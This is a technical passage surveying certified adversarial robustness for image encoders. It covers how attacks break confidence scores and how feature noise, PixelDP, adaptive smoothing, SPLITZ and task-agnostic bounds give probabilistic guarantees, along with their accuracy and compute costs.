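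The experiments tested seven scores on four models and three sets of questions, for 84 combinations. A score's accuracy is how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so chance is 50%. Without an attack, accuracy was typically 72% to 83%. With an attacker who knew which answers were correct, it fell below chance in 83 of the 84 combinations, often to nearly zero.

In a separate test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined a certificate like the one for restricted readouts. If no attack can move any confidence score by more than γ, a correct answer that starts more than 2γ above a wrong one stays above it. For each combination, they calculated the largest γ that would still guarantee a more accurate ranking than one based only on the wording of the answers. They then looked for a witness, a single attacked picture whose score moved by more than this γ.

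They found one in 83 of the 84 combinations. In the remaining combination, the score was less accurate than the answer's wording even without an attack, so there was nothing useful to certify. The other count of 83 has a different exception, the combination that stayed above chance under attack, at 52%. That combination still failed the certificate, because 23% of the tested pictures moved its score by more than the 0.04 limit.

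A single counterexample refutes a uniform bound, but it doesn't show that a score is useless. It is more worrying that 66% of pictures exceeded the limit in the median combination.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained new scores on the same frozen features, with a penalty for changing under attack. On one combination, the lightest penalty gave a ranking accuracy of 86.5% on clean pictures and 6.1% under attack. Increasing the penalty raised accuracy under attack to at most 38.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 62.9%. A readout on frozen features can become more stable only by ignoring the directions that the attack moves, and here those directions carried much of the useful information. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so a more robust encoder might still allow a score that is both stable and informative.

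## Adding noise to the features to cover every readout

The argument against protecting every readout assumes that the encoder is deterministic. If a provider adds random noise to the features, the answers become random too. The provider can then offer a weaker guarantee: no attack within the budget can change the probability of any answer, from any readout, by more than a stated amount.

### What no readout can undo

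Suppose the provider computes g(x), adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and releases the result. The customer receives one point from a cloud around g(x). An attack moves the cloud's centre, but if the move is small, the old and new clouds overlap, so many noisy vectors could have come from either.

The total variation distance measures how far two distributions P and Q are from overlapping completely. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

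$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it is 0.1.

A deterministic readout outputs yes when the noisy features fall in some set of vectors, so an attack can't change the probability of a yes by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the noisy features with and without the attack. The set can be arbitrarily complicated, so the readout can be a language model. The bound also covers readouts that make random choices, because their probabilities are averages over deterministic readouts. In general, no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove a stronger version of this rule that covers every trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

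For two normal clouds with centres a distance D apart, the total variation distance is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

If D = σ, no answer's probability can change by more than 38 percentage points.

The encoder can still tell a panda from a bus, because small changes in the probabilities can add up over a series of steps from one image to the other, each within the budget. With D = σ, three steps allow a change of up to 87 percentage points.

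*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) applies the rule to whole datasets. If the classes keep their shares of the data, a fixed classifier's error rate can't change by more than the average total variation distance between each class's old and new feature distributions. This bound doesn't require added noise, but it limits only an average error rate, so the classifier's answer for a particular image could still change.

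### The bound for normal noise

Knowing how often the readout gives an answer on the clean image leads to a sharper bound. Let p be the probability of yes. We can treat the readout as a detector that reports an attack whenever it doesn't answer yes. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p, and it misses an attack whenever it still answers yes. Dong and colleagues derive the lowest miss rate that any detector can achieve for a given false-alarm rate. If an attack can move the features by at most D, their formula gives

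$$P(\text{yes under attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right).$$

As in the proof for randomized smoothing, the worst readout has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the highest probability an answer can reach. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives both bounds for noise on the input.

In the two-number example, the features are (1, 0.02) and D is 0.3. Let σ also be 0.3. Readout A answers yes when the first feature exceeds 0.5, so its probability of answering yes is Φ(0.5/0.3) = 0.95 on the clean image and at least Φ(1.67 − 1) = 0.75 under attack.

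Readout B answers yes when the second feature is positive, which happens with a probability of only Φ(0.02/0.3), or 0.53. The guaranteed probability is 0.18, which is below 0.5, so B's majority answer has no certificate. The attack that lowers the second input by 0.3 does flip that answer, because it reduces the probability of yes to 0.49.

The majority answer is safe when p exceeds Φ(D/σ), which is 84% here. For a linear readout at distance t from its boundary, p is Φ(t/σ), so the condition is t > D, which is the margin rule again. Adding noise therefore gives no guarantee for a linear readout that fails that rule. Noise helps when a readout has no useful Lipschitz constant, because the customer can estimate p by running the readout, without proving anything about its layers.

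This makes it possible to certify statements about generated text. Suppose a captioning model mentions a dog in 97.7% of its captions for noisy copies of a picture's features. With D = σ, it must still mention one in at least 84% of its captions under attack. If 0.1% of its captions are harmful without an attack, at most 1.8% can be harmful under one. The same displacement bound applies to any yes/no question about the text, but the customer has to estimate p for each question.

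The guarantee assumes that each answer depends on a single noisy vector. A customer who averages n noisy vectors before applying the readout reduces the noise to σ/√n, which multiplies D/σ by √n. With 100 vectors and D = σ, the ratio is 10 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Voting among answers from separate noisy vectors avoids this problem, because the vote only estimates which answer is most probable, and the bound applies to that probability.

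### PixelDP

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, the first system of this kind. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that nobody can tell from the result whether one person's record was included. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

The network computes h(g(x) + η), where η is the noise. Let M(x) be its random output. The privacy condition requires, for every set S of outputs and every attacked image x′ within the budget,

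$$P(M(x)\in S) \;\le\; e^{\kappa}\,P(M(x')\in S)+\beta.$$

(The usual symbols for κ and β are ε and δ.) The label is certified if the top class's average score exceeds e^{2κ} times the highest rival's average plus (1 + e^κ)β. To meet the privacy condition with normal noise, PixelDP uses

$$\sigma = \frac{D}{\kappa}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\beta)}, \qquad \kappa\le 1.$$

With the settings in the experiments, κ = 1 and β = 0.05, σ is about 2.5 times D. For two classes, PixelDP's formula then requires the winning class to have an average score of about 90%, while the bound from Dong and colleagues requires only 65%. At D = σ, PixelDP's formula can't certify any answer, including A's.

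Lecuyer and colleagues considered several places to add the noise. If it goes on the image, D is the attacker's budget, and the guarantee covers every encoder and every readout because both count as later processing. However, the encoder has to run on each noisy copy and tolerate the noise. If the noise goes on the features, the encoder runs only once, but someone has to prove a bound on how far the attacker can move the features.

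Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding noise early, for example after the first layer, because bounds get looser with depth. For ImageNet, they put the noise inside a small separate network that reconstructs the image before an existing classifier processes it. No connection may bypass the noise, since a readout that also received the clean features could use those instead of the noisy ones.

A network can learn to drown out fixed noise by making its features larger, so PixelDP limits the sensitivity of the layers before the noise throughout training. Training without noise avoids this problem, but the resulting networks had almost no certified accuracy.

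The table shows accuracy on clean images for networks designed to withstand different Euclidean attack sizes.

| Attack size in the design | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 96.3% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 79.6% | 70.9% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 28.2% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

The paper's text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at 1.0, but this may be an error, since 37.7% is the ImageNet figure. On ImageNet, the network designed for 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% for attacks smaller than 0.09, and the network designed for 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% for attacks up to 0.2. Computing a certificate typically took 300 noisy runs, or 0.42 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which is 42 times as long as a single run.

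### Later versions

PixelDP's radii were small partly because its privacy accounting was loose. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) repeated the privacy argument with the formula from Dong and colleagues and obtained the same radius that Cohen and colleagues had obtained for smoothing.

They then used the privacy theory to process an image in two steps. A network looks at one noisy copy and produces a mask w, which gives each input value a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. If an attacker can change each value by r, the masked image moves by at most r‖w‖₂, so hiding irrelevant areas reduces the noise needed for the same guarantee. The two noisy copies together have a ratio of

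$$\frac{D}{\sigma}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{D_1}{\sigma_1}\right)^2+\left(\frac{D_2}{\sigma_2}\right)^2}.$$

On face photographs, the task was to determine whether the mouth was slightly open. For changes of up to 0.004 per value, about one brightness level, the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, where the relevant area is often larger, the gain was at most 1.6 points. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 50,000 samples took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

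Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, return to noise inside the network. They smooth the part after the noise to get a feature-space radius R_F, as REaaS clients can do with their own classifiers. They then divide R_F by a Lipschitz constant L_γ that holds for the earlier layers within distance γ of the image:

$$R=\max_{\gamma\ge0}\;\min\left\{\frac{R_F}{L_\gamma},\,\gamma\right\}.$$

The minimum is necessary because L_γ applies only to changes no larger than γ. If R_F is 0.3 and the constant is 0.5 within distance 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4, not 0.6. If the constant is 0.6 within distance 0.5, the radius rises to 0.5.

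| CIFAR-10 method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing over the image (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| SPLITZ | 71.3% | 63.2% | 43.2% |

On ImageNet, SPLITZ reaches 43.2% at radius 1, below the 54.3% that Zhong and Tandon list for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser. At radius 2, SPLITZ leads with 31.2% against 29.5%. SPLITZ adds the noise after a single convolutional layer, so the "readout" is nearly the whole network, and these results don't show that a general-purpose encoder can have the same guarantee. Zhong and Tandon also estimate layer norms with the power method, which can make the radii too large if it stops early.

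Work from 2026 uses noise inside networks in several ways, not all of which guarantee overlap:

- *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds normal noise to the internal features of classifiers that reason through named concepts. Its radius applies to changes in those features, so a guarantee for changes to the image would also need a bound on the encoder.
- *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats noise in training and noise at test time as one random procedure, to cover attackers who tamper with the training data.
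- *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) multiplies features by random numbers between 0 and 1. This limits how far the features move but doesn't make nearby feature vectors overlap. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a feature's sign, so readout B would still answer yes every time on the clean image and no every time under attack.

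### Bounding the loss on any task

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, use noisy features to bound the average loss on tasks that are unknown when the encoder is trained. Their encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each feature, and the readout receives a random draw from that distribution. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

$$\text{attacked loss} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_x\,\|\,P_{x'}\big)\Big]}.$$

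Here P_x is the distribution of noisy features for x, x′ ranges over the allowed attacks on x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof uses the processing rule. Replacing one feature distribution with another raises the average loss by at most M times their total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2).

The second term depends on neither the labels nor the readout, so a provider can reduce it in training. Nguyen and colleagues chose a divergence rather than a distance because an encoder can reduce distances just by shrinking its features. With fixed normal noise of standard deviation σ, the divergence is D²/(2σ²). It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result for deterministic encoders.

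The theorem requires noise that makes every feature vector possible for every image, as normally distributed noise does. The new task's images must come from the same distribution over which the expectation is taken. The loss must have an upper limit, which the usual classification loss lacks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every class a minimum probability of e^−M.

That minimum must be below 1/C for C classes, so M must exceed ln C, which is also the loss from guessing at random. With 1,000 classes, M is at least 6.9. The bound can therefore be valid but too loose to be useful. For readout A with D = σ and M = 3, it allows the loss to rise by 1.5, while guessing at random between yes and no gives a loss of only 0.69.

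The method also doesn't certify the second term. Nguyen and colleagues can calculate the divergence exactly for any two images, but they search for the worst attack with PGD, which may miss it.

The measured gains over RoCL, the adversarially trained encoder from the REaaS comparison, are modest. The readouts were trained without attacks. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

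| Dataset and maximum-norm budget | RoCL | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.7% / 40.3% | 82.3% / 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 83.7% / 9.6% | 82.3% / 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 52.2% / 22.0% | 53.8% / 24.8% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 52.5% / 23.2% | 51.2% / 25.7% |

Robust features helped much more when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, they gave 37.6% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 15.3% for adversarial training from scratch on the same labels.

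*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) also aims to protect tasks not known in advance by placing a robust autoencoder in front of an unchanged model. Its analysis relies on bounded losses and finite Lipschitz constants, so it doesn't cover every possible readout.

### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee depends on a proven bound on D, which measurements with PGD can't provide. If there is no useful layer-by-layer bound for an encoder such as CLIP, its provider could add noise to the image instead of to the features.

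A guarantee about probabilities also allows some failures. If readout A answers from one noisy vector, an attack can make it wrong up to 25% of the time. An attacker who can try four times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Voting over many noisy draws makes failure much rarer, but sampling error still leaves a small chance of a false certificate. Hu and colleagues consider even a rate below 0.1% too high for security-critical uses.

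The vote requires running the readout once per draw, which is fast for a linear layer but slow for a language model. LLaVA took about half a second per picture in tests by Xia and colleagues, so 300 draws would take about two and a half minutes and 10,000 would take more than an hour. Averaging the features first would need only one run of the language model, but the guarantee would no longer cover every readout.

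Shrinking the features still makes a guarantee look better, but it now makes a readout's answer harder to confirm. If the provider divides the features by 100 but keeps σ at 0.3, D/σ falls from 1 to 0.01 and A's probability of yes falls from 95% to 50.7%. A's majority answer is still safe in theory, but confirming it would take several hundred thousand samples instead of a few hundred.

The most basic cost is lost detail, because the processing rule applies to real differences between images as well as to attacks. If two equally likely images have features a distance d apart, no readout can identify the right one from a single noisy vector with a probability above

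$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right).$$

For a readout to tell two images apart with 99% accuracy, d must be at least 4.65σ. When σ = D, their features must be at least 4.65 times as far apart as an attack can move the features of either image. In the example, two images with the same first input and second inputs of 0.2 and −0.2 have features only 0.04 apart, so no readout can tell them apart with more than 53% accuracy.

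Matching the noise to how far each feature can move preserves more detail. In the example, the second feature can move by only 0.03, so the provider can give it noise of 0.03 and keep 0.3 for the first feature. An attack still moves the features by at most 1 when measured in units of the noise, so A's guarantee stays the same. B's probability of yes rises from 53% to 75% on the clean image, and its guaranteed probability under attack rises from 18% to 37%. B's majority answer still has no certificate, and reducing the second input by 0.3 lowers its probability of yes to exactly 37%.
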